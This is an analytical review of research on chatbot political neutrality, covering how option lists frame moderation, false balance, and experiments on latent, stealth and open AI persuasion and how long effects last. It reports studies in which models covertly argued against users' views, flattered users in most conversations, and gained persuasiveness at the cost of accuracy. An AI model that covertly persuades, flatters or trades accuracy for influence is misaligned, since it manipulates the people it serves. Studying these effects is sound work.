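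The midpoint of the scale is the simplest standard and the easiest to manipulate. A single proposal for $50 would raise the midpoint from $12.50 to $25.

### The case against the middle

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, a position would not be right just because it was in the middle. In the United States in the 1850s, one position between abolishing slavery and expanding it was to ban it from new territories but leave it alone in the South, which would have kept millions of people enslaved.

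Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a political position too. Avoiding a position isn't neutral either, since inaction favors whichever side is already stronger. They imagine a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies with the current share, which a reader could take as an endorsement. A chatbot that answered the wage question with only the current federal minimum, $7.25, could favor existing policy in the same way. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business raises a similar concern, that models trained to sound neutral may reinforce the status quo.

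A compromise between two camps may also have far fewer supporters than either camp. In the gun control example, a chatbot that presented the mixed view as the sensible center would be recommending something that only about one participant in twenty believed.

Favoring the middle can be reasonable on some questions. When many people estimate an unknown quantity and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports pooling many independent judgments about a fact, but it doesn't justify trusting the midpoint of three figures that a model happened to list, and it doesn't apply to disagreements about what matters.

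### False balance and omission

Presenting several positions can mislead people when the evidence clearly favors one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called *false balance*, as a risk of Overton pluralism. For example, giving equal space to the claims that human emissions do and don't warm the planet would make a settled question look open. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a model that treated them equally might have to use worse sources for one side.

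Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A chatbot could say that few economists expect a particular outcome, or that about 5% of people hold a particular view. This would correct the impression that all the positions on a list are equally credible, but telling users what other people think could itself influence them.

False balance is a much weaker objection on questions of value. No experiment can show whether the state should execute murderers, so giving only the case against execution doesn't prevent a factual error. It omits a view that most Americans hold, and a reader who didn't know how common the view is could conclude that it has no serious defenders. Omitting a widely held position on such questions slants an answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

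Most political questions combine facts and values. Evidence can favor one side on whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment in rural Texas, but whether higher pay would justify any job losses is a value judgment. A fair answer could report the evidence on the first question without artificial balance and give a range of views on the second. Separating the two would be harder in a list of possible minimum wages, because each figure reflects both a prediction and a judgment about what to give up.

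The same distinction affects how to read the Washington Post results. The Decoder cautions that some right-leaning positions in the test conflicted with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so asking a chatbot to defend them would mean treating facts or basic rights as relative. These are different problems, because a commitment to human rights is a moral standard, not an empirical finding. When the Post asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, which was that it could strengthen the economy. Whether Gemini showed balance or poor judgment depends on whether conquest is a reasonable option, and evidence alone can't decide that.

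Users may not see a model as more neutral when it covers more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models on how many viewpoints their answers represented and how politically slanted people judged those answers to be. The models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. With only seven models, the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance, but a relationship is plausible because a bland answer can seem neutral by leaving out anything people might object to.

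### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and should be objective by default, with the user in control. Under its Model Spec, models should assume an objective point of view and be willing to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules in the version that *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists, so users can override them. Someone who asks for the best case for $25 should get it, and the model wouldn't need to mention $12.

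When Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", as Poole-Dayan and colleagues note. That goal suits a yes-or-no question better than a choice among several wages, where one must first decide which two positions count as the sides.

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that calls for language models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Mediaite). The order applies to models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly regulate what chatbots tell the public, but it could still affect them because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The order seems to have had little effect on chatbots' political leanings at first. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had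 changed little in response to the political shift in Washington.

These demands can conflict because "neutral" has several meanings. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A chatbot would be neutral in procedure if it applied the same rule to every list, in aim if it had no political agenda, and in effect only if its answers left every position as popular as before. Rawls thought political institutions could not be neutral in effect because they always make some ways of life easier to follow than others. OpenAI's ban on steering users concerns aim, and Meta's goal of explaining both sides is closest to procedure. A model could satisfy both and still make $15 look moderate, since range effects don't depend on anyone's intentions.

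Neither the executive order's phrase nor Meta's goal specifies a reference standard. OpenAI comes closer with its rule that attention should reflect how widely people accept a view and how good the evidence is. But the rule doesn't specify which people count or what to do when a popular view has weak evidence. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, sees "no clean solution". He advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on and where they will be neutral. He also raises the possibility of companies offering several models with different political views, so that no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. This would make each model's slant easier to recognize, but people would probably choose the model that already agreed with them, and the range of positions it presented would then be centered near their existing views.

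## Do selective or slanted answers shift opinions without an instruction to persuade?

A slant in a chatbot's answers matters politically only if it changes what people think. Chatbots can persuade people when instructed to, but it is less clear whether their ordinary answers change minds. Someone who asks what the minimum wage should be, for example, usually gets an answer that nobody designed to persuade her. *Latent influence* is a change in users' opinions that a model causes without any instruction to persuade. In *stealth persuasion*, someone instructs the model to persuade, and the user doesn't know about the instruction.

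In many experiments, researchers tell a model which opinion to hold but don't ask it to convince anyone. Opinions usually shifted when the model had a side to defend, but the results conflict when it had none.

### Models with no side to defend

History is a good place to look for latent influence because people who ask about a past event usually want facts, not a debate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. One group read text from Wikipedia, and another read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Everyone then answered questions on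 related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57 and Wikipedia's 3.47. The difference is 0.14 SD, about what would result if one reader in ten moved a full step to the left and the rest did not move. It is statistically significant for the whole sample, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. That is odd, because a shift in the overall average has to come from some of these readers. The separate groups may have been too small to show the shift, although a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within them.

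The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4o's summaries moved people to the left or Wikipedia's moved them to the right, because there was no comparison group that read nothing. The texts described events rather than listing positions, and they differed in wording and in which details they emphasized. The lean doesn't seem limited to these two events. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events, including anti-union protests, in a liberal way even without the instruction to act as a historian.

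Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found that opinions shifted after spoken conversations with a model. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Some then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and in one group the model had no stance to maintain. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. After adjustment for starting views, people who talked to the no-stance model ended up 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.27. People who had started nearer to "too far" moved more, as one would expect if the model argued from a fixed position and pulled everyone toward it.

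Frantzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o leaned toward "not far enough" by default. But people in the control group spoke only briefly and got no reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lean. Discussing feminism aloud for ten minutes with any polite partner might make people more reluctant to say that it has gone too far. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect from this social pressure. They also tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

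The most direct test of latent influence, reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found none. The researchers first measured the positions of 43 models, partly by asking them to answer survey questions as a US voter. Models that were moderate on average often had strong positions on particular issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Testing only for a shift to the left could therefore have missed its influence on some topics. To avoid this, the researchers picked the most liberal and most conservative models separately for each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes.

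They then asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed one proposal on each topic. They randomly assigned whether a participant first spent three minutes discussing the proposal with a model, which way that model leaned, and what instructions it had. Conversations with models instructed only to stay on topic and behave naturally moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the model's measured position, which is well within the margin of error.

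This rules out large effects but not small ones. If half of people would otherwise support a proposal, the margin of error allows a gap of about 4 percentage points between those who talked to conservative-leaning models and those who talked to liberal-leaning ones. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest gap worth caring about was roughly 11 points, calculated the same way. A two-answer question also misses anyone who becomes less sure of a view without giving it up.

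The models may also have shown little slant in these conversations. Chats with the uninstructed models ended on the side the model was expected to favor 50% of the time, no more often than chance. A model that answers a survey like a liberal voter can still give a balanced reply to someone who asks about gun control. Aldahoul and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave five other models political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of language models rated between 64% and 80% of the answers neutral. The null result may therefore reflect how rarely the slant came through in a short chat rather than how well people resist it.

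All three findings could be correct. Few people have a settled view of a 1919 strike, while most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times. Feminism is familiar too, but the conversations about it lasted three times as long as those in the American experiment. Both positive results also come from GPT-4o, which could have leaned more strongly or visibly than the models Aldahoul and colleagues used.

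### Models with a side to defend

In the same experiments, when Aldahoul and colleagues gently instructed models to argue for or against a proposal, opinions shifted toward the model's side by 10.6 percentage points more than with uninstructed models. Participants saw only an ordinary chat window, so the persuasion was covert. The instruction worked in both directions, although people moved less when the model argued against their own party. The study also reports an average shift of 3.5 points across instructed and uninstructed models, but the instructed ones account for it.

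Language models can shift opinions without an instruction to persuade, though. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write its historical summaries from a liberal or a conservative point of view, using opinions from survey data. The liberal summaries raised readers' average score by 0.21 points compared with Wikipedia, about twice as much as the default summaries, and had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives. The conservative summaries lowered the average by 0.11 points, mostly among readers who were already conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate, so word choice and emphasis were enough to shift opinions.

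Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to maintain a stance on feminism if it could, again without telling it to persuade. Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction, while those who heard that it had gone too far moved 0.38 points the other way. The researchers suggest that the model argued better for the position it already leaned toward. It used outside evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. With people who disagreed with the stance it was defending, it addressed their reasons 83% of the time when defending "not far enough" but only about a quarter of the time when defending "too far".

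However, the asymmetry depends on the comparison group. Compared with the no-stance model instead of the control group, "not far enough" moved people by 0.59 points and "too far" by 0.75, so the two stances were about equally effective. Both started from a model that already leaned one way. The choice of baseline matters for a regulator who wants to know what an instruction adds, as opposed to what the whole product does to opinion.

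Flattery doesn't obviously explain the shifts. The researchers used another language model to check the transcripts for excessive agreement or softened criticism, and it detected some in 98% of the no-stance conversations and 87% of the others. People in the flattering conversations found the model more persuasive and more on their side, but their opinions didn't change measurably more than other people's. However, because so few conversations were free of flattery, the estimate of its effect is uncertain by about half a point either way, which is more than the entire effect of the no-stance model.

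The clearest effect on a decision comes from an older model, GPT-3.5. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the model. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They sent the model a draft budget, discussed it, and submitted a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose model opposed their party.

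| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the model's politics. Four of them, including both changes for education, differed significantly from the changes people made after talking to the neutral model. These are sizable revisions after an average of about five messages, but people can revise an imaginary city budget more easily than their vote.

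Fisher and colleagues then compared the models' answers. The partisan versions emphasized different topics, but their persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, didn't differ significantly from the neutral version's. The conservative model gave more attention to security and safety, and the liberal one to fairness and the economy. A chatbot can similarly make a high minimum wage sound attractive by discussing rent and poverty, or unattractive by discussing small businesses, while listing the same figures both times.

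The models could also have influenced participants by suggesting specific numbers. Nearly half the participants asked for the model's opinion on how to divide the budget. If it replied with its own division, that would have given them an anchor as well as an argument, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

In the other task, participants gave their views on obscure policies before and after asking a model about them. Some were policies that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. On these, Democrats moved toward the position of whichever partisan model they used. Republicans moved toward the liberal model's position, but the conservative model had no detectable effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it. On policies that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, the conservative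 model reduced support in both parties, while the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one.

The reason was that the neutral model had itself moved both parties to the left on those policies. It had refused to take a stance on 76% of the propositions in the Political Compass Test, so a model can look neutral on a test and still change opinions. This may be another case of latent influence. But about four in five participants began by asking what the policy was, and some may have liked multifamily housing once they knew what it meant. A group that read only a plain definition would have helped distinguish these explanations.

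### Does a slanted chatbot ever backfire?

If people resent a chatbot that argues against their values, its slant could push them the other way. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect. The researchers asked 336 Americans to rate their preferred level of defense spending on an eight-point scale, before and after talking with one of three chatbots. One favored lower spending, one favored higher spending and one was neutral. The researchers say the chatbots gave the same accurate facts but framed them with different values, so any effect would come from the framing alone.

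Their published instructions don't fit that description very well, because they told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince the user" to change the military budget. Both chatbots were also told to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, so they differed at least as much in the conclusion they argued for as in their values. The instructions list no facts, so each conversation could have covered different ones. The experiment is better evidence about stealth persuasion than about framing alone.

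On average, people's preferred spending level rose by 0.18 points after they used the chatbot that favored higher spending and fell by 0.25 after they used the neutral one, a statistically significant difference. It fell by 0.44 after they used the chatbot that favored cuts, which isn't significantly different from the neutral result. A before-and-after comparison without the neutral group would have made the whole 0.44-point drop look like persuasion.

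The evidence for a backfire effect is weaker than the paper suggests. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored cuts, 12 supported more spending. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The paper's reading of the conversations also found that eight of those 12 had chosen a lower figure for defense and wanted more money for things like healthcare and infrastructure, so it isn't clear that they resisted the chatbot.

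Among liberals, the chatbot that favored higher spending doesn't seem to have backfired. After using it, 37% raised their preferred spending and 11% lowered it, compared with 13% each among liberals who used the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues say that over half of liberals resisted the slanted chatbot, but most of that group didn't change their answers. Some individuals may well have hardened their views, but the experiment doesn't show that the slant caused it.

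### When the model changes its mind instead

Users and language models can influence each other in conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans and gave each person one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated GPT-4o, which had instructions to start from the opposite side. In one of these groups, it also had personal information about the user. A third group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

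People's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after the ordinary debate and 0.75 points after the fixed statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's own position, which the researchers measured by asking it for a rating at the end, moved by 1.19 points, usually toward neutral without switching sides. When GPT-4o knew more about the user, its position moved by 1.48 points, but users' opinions again changed little more than those of people who read the statement.

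This is good evidence that debating a chatbot changed opinions no more than reading a statement did, but weaker evidence that chatbots don't change opinions, because the comparison group also read an argument against their views. The reported changes also don't show direction, so they combine persuasion with any random difference between two answers to the same question.

Another result from the study suggests that some users did move toward the model. In the ordinary debates, the distance between the user and GPT-4o shrank by 1.75 points. GPT-4o's movement explains at most 1.19 of those points, so users must have moved at least 0.56 points on average. The summary that opinions "barely shifted" is therefore true only relative to the fixed statement.

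A chatbot that first calls $15 the moderate choice might call $12 moderate after a user objects a few times. The first answer could then have less influence than an experiment with a fixed text would suggest. But the user would also no longer see an opposing view, and might take the change as confirmation that $12 had been the sensible figure all along.

### Chatbots that aim for the middle

Some researchers want to use chatbots to move people toward the center. For the first of two experiments in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), Walter asked 811 Americans in December 2024 how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, was to keep the current level of support, and Walter excluded everyone who chose it. The rest talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes.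 In the treatment group, GPT-4o had instructions to persuade them to choose 4, along with fact-checked arguments for use on either side.

The conversation brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control conversation did, with a margin of error of about 0.13. That average is equivalent to about four in ten people each moving one point, and most participants gave the same answer as before. The average gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%. Walter still detected an effect about a month later, in a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study.

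The control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion, so part of the 0.39 points could reflect a push away from the middle in the control group. Any such push was probably weak, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group didn't change. People liked and trusted the control chatbot more, but reported learning more from the one that aimed for the middle.

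Walter's second experiment suggests that conversation may add little. In August 2025, people with views on either side of an immigration question talked to a chatbot, talked to a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them, or read a plain list of arguments. All three groups had the same arguments available. On average, each group moved toward the midpoint, although the change in the group that talked to a person could have been due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly, and the list did at least as well as the chatbot.

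This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter again left out people at the midpoint. Part of the shift toward the middle could therefore have happened without any arguments, because people's answers to survey questions vary a little from one occasion to the next. Some people who chose 5 the first time would have chosen 4 on another day, and the sample included nobody who started at 4 and could offset them by moving outward.

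A chatbot may be able to shift opinions without making arguments of its own. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants and a chatbot that uses Socratic dialogue to prompt people to spell out the arguments for their positions. In the first experiment, the dialogue moderated extreme positions on mental-health restrictions for gun owners more than did reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, or an AI that corrected their grammar.

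The second experiment compared the Socratic chatbot with the grammar checker on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme positions became more moderate, gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest on abortion, where the two parties already agreed most. They were concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, had little contact with the other party or tended to follow political leaders' cues. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

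In the transcripts, people considered more alternative perspectives but didn't make better arguments, which makes it harder to attribute the change to persuasion by a better argument. Participants also felt as much in control of their opinions as people in the comparison groups did. But a chatbot can also introduce a position by asking a question. If it asks someone who wants a $25 minimum wage why she wouldn't accept $15, it has chosen which alternative she considers.

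### Whoever writes the scale sets the target

Someone has to define the middle before a chatbot can aim for it. Walter uses the midpoint of the scale, which he defends as a natural, neutral reference point. He argues that most people favor less polarization in general but disagree as soon as anyone names a particular position to aim for. He adds that the midpoint was the most popular answer before he excluded the people who chose it.

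The second argument is stronger than the first because it uses public opinion as a standard independent of the scale. The scale's midpoint depends on how a researcher words the answers. On Ukraine, the chatbot argued for keeping support at its current level. If the government had been sending half as much aid that month, the same instructions would have moved people toward that lower level, and this would still have counted as depolarization in the experiment.

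The immigration question shows how wording can place a moderate person away from the midpoint of the scale. It asked whether people agreed that the US should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, with "in between" as the midpoint. Someone who wants the number to stay the same should disagree, which would put her on the same side as people who want far more immigration. The chatbot would then try to move her toward a reduction. If the question had asked about an increase instead, she would still disagree, and the chatbot would try to move her toward admitting more people.

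The two wage lists would create the same problem. Suppose one research team puts $12 at the midpoint of its scale and another uses $15. If a user wants $13.50, the first team's chatbot would argue for a lower minimum wage and the second team's would argue for a higher one. Each chatbot could bring users closer to its own midpoint. Both teams could then report less polarization, even though one had lowered the wage that people favor and the other had raised it.

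Labels on a scale can also make a small change sound larger. Shu and colleagues describe the difference between their Wikipedia and GPT-4o readers as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. The two groups averaged 3.47 and 3.57, on either side of the midpoint between "moderate" at 3 and "somewhat liberal" at 4. The same difference between 3.1 and 3.2 would have stayed within "moderate".

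### What changed along with the options

The experiments in this section mostly varied how much space and argument each position got, usually together with something else.

| Study | Instructions to the model | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Act as a historian, or write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint | Wording, emphasis and choice of details |
| Frantzi and colleagues | No stance, or maintain an assigned one | Position defended, evidence, hedging and attention to the user's reasons |
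| Aldahoul and colleagues | Behave naturally, or argue for one side | The model itself, the position it defended and its arguments |
| Fisher and colleagues | Respond as a partisan, or stay neutral | Topics emphasized, arguments and possibly suggested budgets |
| Wise and colleagues | Persuade the user to raise or lower spending, or stay neutral | Position defended, arguments, tone and possibly facts |
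| Jiang and colleagues | Argue against the user's view | Debate or fixed statement, and personal information about the user |
| Walter | Move the user to the midpoint, or reinforce the user's view | Target position, arguments, tone and new information |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Ask for the user's reasons, or help in another way | The activity itself |

None of these experiments kept the facts, arguments and tone the same while changing only which positions people saw. A liberal model that led a Republican to budget more for education may have made a larger figure look normal, given a good reason for it, or mentioned something the participant hadn't known. The experiments also measured what people favored or chose, so they can't show whether people's sense of what counts as moderate changed first.

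## How large and lasting is AI influence on opinion outside an experiment?

People in the experiments on slanted answers had to discuss a particular topic, and most of them gave their opinions minutes later. Outside an experiment, someone may never ask a chatbot about the minimum wage. If she does, she may hear the opposite case from a friend the next day and forget both before she votes. Influence is probably weaker in everyday life, unless the effects of many conversations add up.

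Open persuasion, in which a model argues for one side, shows roughly how far a conversation can move people who are paying attention. A list of wage figures that makes $15 look moderate contains no open argument, so its effect on opinion is probably smaller.

### What open persuasion achieves

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, which were told to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports a typical shift of around 10 points compared with a control group.

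Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This matters for everyday use, where many people read one answer and leave.

Models seem to persuade mainly by providing information. When the researchers told models to provide facts and evidence, opinions shifted by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told models only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, three wage figures would add 0.9 points, but even this may be too high, because a figure on a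 list isn't an argument.

Developers' choices could matter more than the size of the model. Using ten times as much computing power in training made models about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Persuasion during elections

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Lin and colleagues tested this with voters in three countries in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month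 later.

The average combines two unequal shifts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris after talking to the model that supported her, while Harris supporters moved just over two points toward Trump. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes the larger shift as roughly four times the average effect of traditional political ads. But the conversations took about six minutes, so if the ads ran for 30 seconds, the ads had a larger effect per second.

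Effects were much larger elsewhere. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, a model that argued for a less favored candidate moved people roughly 10 points. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts on whether to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had known of Trump for years by 2024, but probably few Massachusetts voters had thought much about psychedelics. If familiarity explains the difference, models could sway opinion more on a state wage bill that gets little attention than on a presidential race. However, the countries and questions also differed in many other ways.

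Few of the conversations changed how people planned to vote. People came to like the opposing candidate more without thinking less of their own, so a shift of four points usually didn't change their first choice.

The models in these experiments relied heavily on factual claims, most of them accurate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warns that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. A selective set of options can mislead in the same way.

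### Better than human experts

By 2026, models could out-persuade people who argue for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people discussed policies or a charity by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on ten British policy questions, compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

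| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them. The coaching narrowed the gap, but they were still about 4 points behind.

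The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human speed and length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People were poor at telling which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

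The advantage extended to donations when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21. Persuasion can also produce political action, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

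### How much remains months later?

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, close to the one-third that Lin and colleagues found. In September 2026, researchers recontacted participants from the comparison with experts, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants a new chance to donate and found no lasting effect on giving.

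The 1.9 points are about 14% of the original effect, though the margin of error allows anything from 3% to 26%. Even so, the effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, only 1% would be left after five months. Most of the loss probably comes early, and a small part of the effect may last much longer. This is a rough estimate because the one-month and later figures come from different studies.

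A lasting shift of 1.9 points is hard to explain as participants being polite to the researchers. But it is small, given that the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and used some of the most persuasive systems anyone had tested.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best field evidence comes from Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. He didn't tell one group that he had built their chatbot to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single conversation in which a model openly tried to persuade them.

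Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers follow a bell curve, the first effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, and the second to about the 64th.

People from the same pool changed their views substantially when a model discussed the policy openly. This makes the small stealth effect much more informative, because it is hard to attribute to fixed views on the policy or a survey too crude to detect a change. The shift in the open conversation is also in line with the earlier experiments, since 0.36 SD would be about 10 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 28.

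The stealth effect may be zero. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD, and adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce it. Either way, an effect near 0.36 SD is very unlikely.

Exposure is the most obvious reason for the difference. Everyone in the open conversation heard the arguments, while the stealth chatbot had to wait for an opening. The average effect on a group depends on both steps:

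average effect = share of people who encounter the arguments × effect on those people

If a tenth of the stealth group had encountered arguments as effective as the open conversation, the average would have been 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would be the same if everyone had encountered arguments that were a tenth as effective. That is also possible, because a remark about economic policy in the middle of an answer about something else can't include dozens of facts, and the user may skip it.

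Timing may explain part of the tenfold difference, because people in the stealth group could forget an argument from the second week by the eighth, whereas the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. But forgetting can't easily explain all of it. If 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, it would still be 0.14 SD, about four times the stealth effect.

### How close is this to everyday framing?

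Kalla's experiment is the closest evidence on how a chatbot's choice of options might affect opinion over time, because people used the chatbot for weeks, the topic came up as they used it, and the influence was hidden. The comparison with an unmodified chatbot also separates the effect of the hidden arguments from the effect of using a chatbot at all.

That same comparison leaves out any influence the two chatbots had in common. If the unmodified chatbot already listed wages in a way that made $15 look moderate, the modified one probably did much the same, and the difference between the groups would not include that effect. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of stealth instructions and provides little evidence about latent influence from a model's usual answers.

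It also tested arguments rather than sets of options. A hidden argument gives the user a claim to disagree with, while a list of $12, $15 and $25 may seem to contain nothing to disagree with. But the list gives no reason to want a higher wage, so it might change only how moderate $15 seems.

Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions. A chatbot that habitually gave the same list would push everyone the same way, including people who already agreed. Its effect on the average person might be smaller, but the effects on different users would not cancel out.

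Having to wait for a topic to arise limits a chatbot's influence, but this limit doesn't always apply to option sets. Someone who asks what the minimum wage should be has raised the topic herself and wants to read the answer. For her, the effect among people who encounter the framing matters more than the average over everyone who uses the chatbot. That average can be tiny even if the effect on people who ask is noticeable. The GPT-4o summaries that Shu and colleagues tested shifted opinions by 0.14 SD when everyone had to read them. If only a quarter of users had read them, the average would have been 0.035 SD, about the same as the stealth effect.

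### Getting people to listen

Researchers had identified exposure as the bottleneck before the eight-week experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into a "receive" step, in which people encounter a message, and an "accept" step, in which it convinces them. In most experiments, researchers pay to expose people to a message and then measure whether it convinces them.

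Chen and colleagues combined two survey experiments with a simulation of the cost of reaching voters. Simon reports their estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, a campaign with the same budget would persuade at most about twice as many people by using AI. Nearly all of the AI cost is for getting voters to have the conversation.

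Campaign texting shows how hard it is for AI to shift opinion outside an experiment. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* covers campaigns that used AI to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7% of targeted voters in one campaign replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that makes 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if each long conversation moved someone 10 points, the average shift across all 100,000 would be at most 0.034 points.
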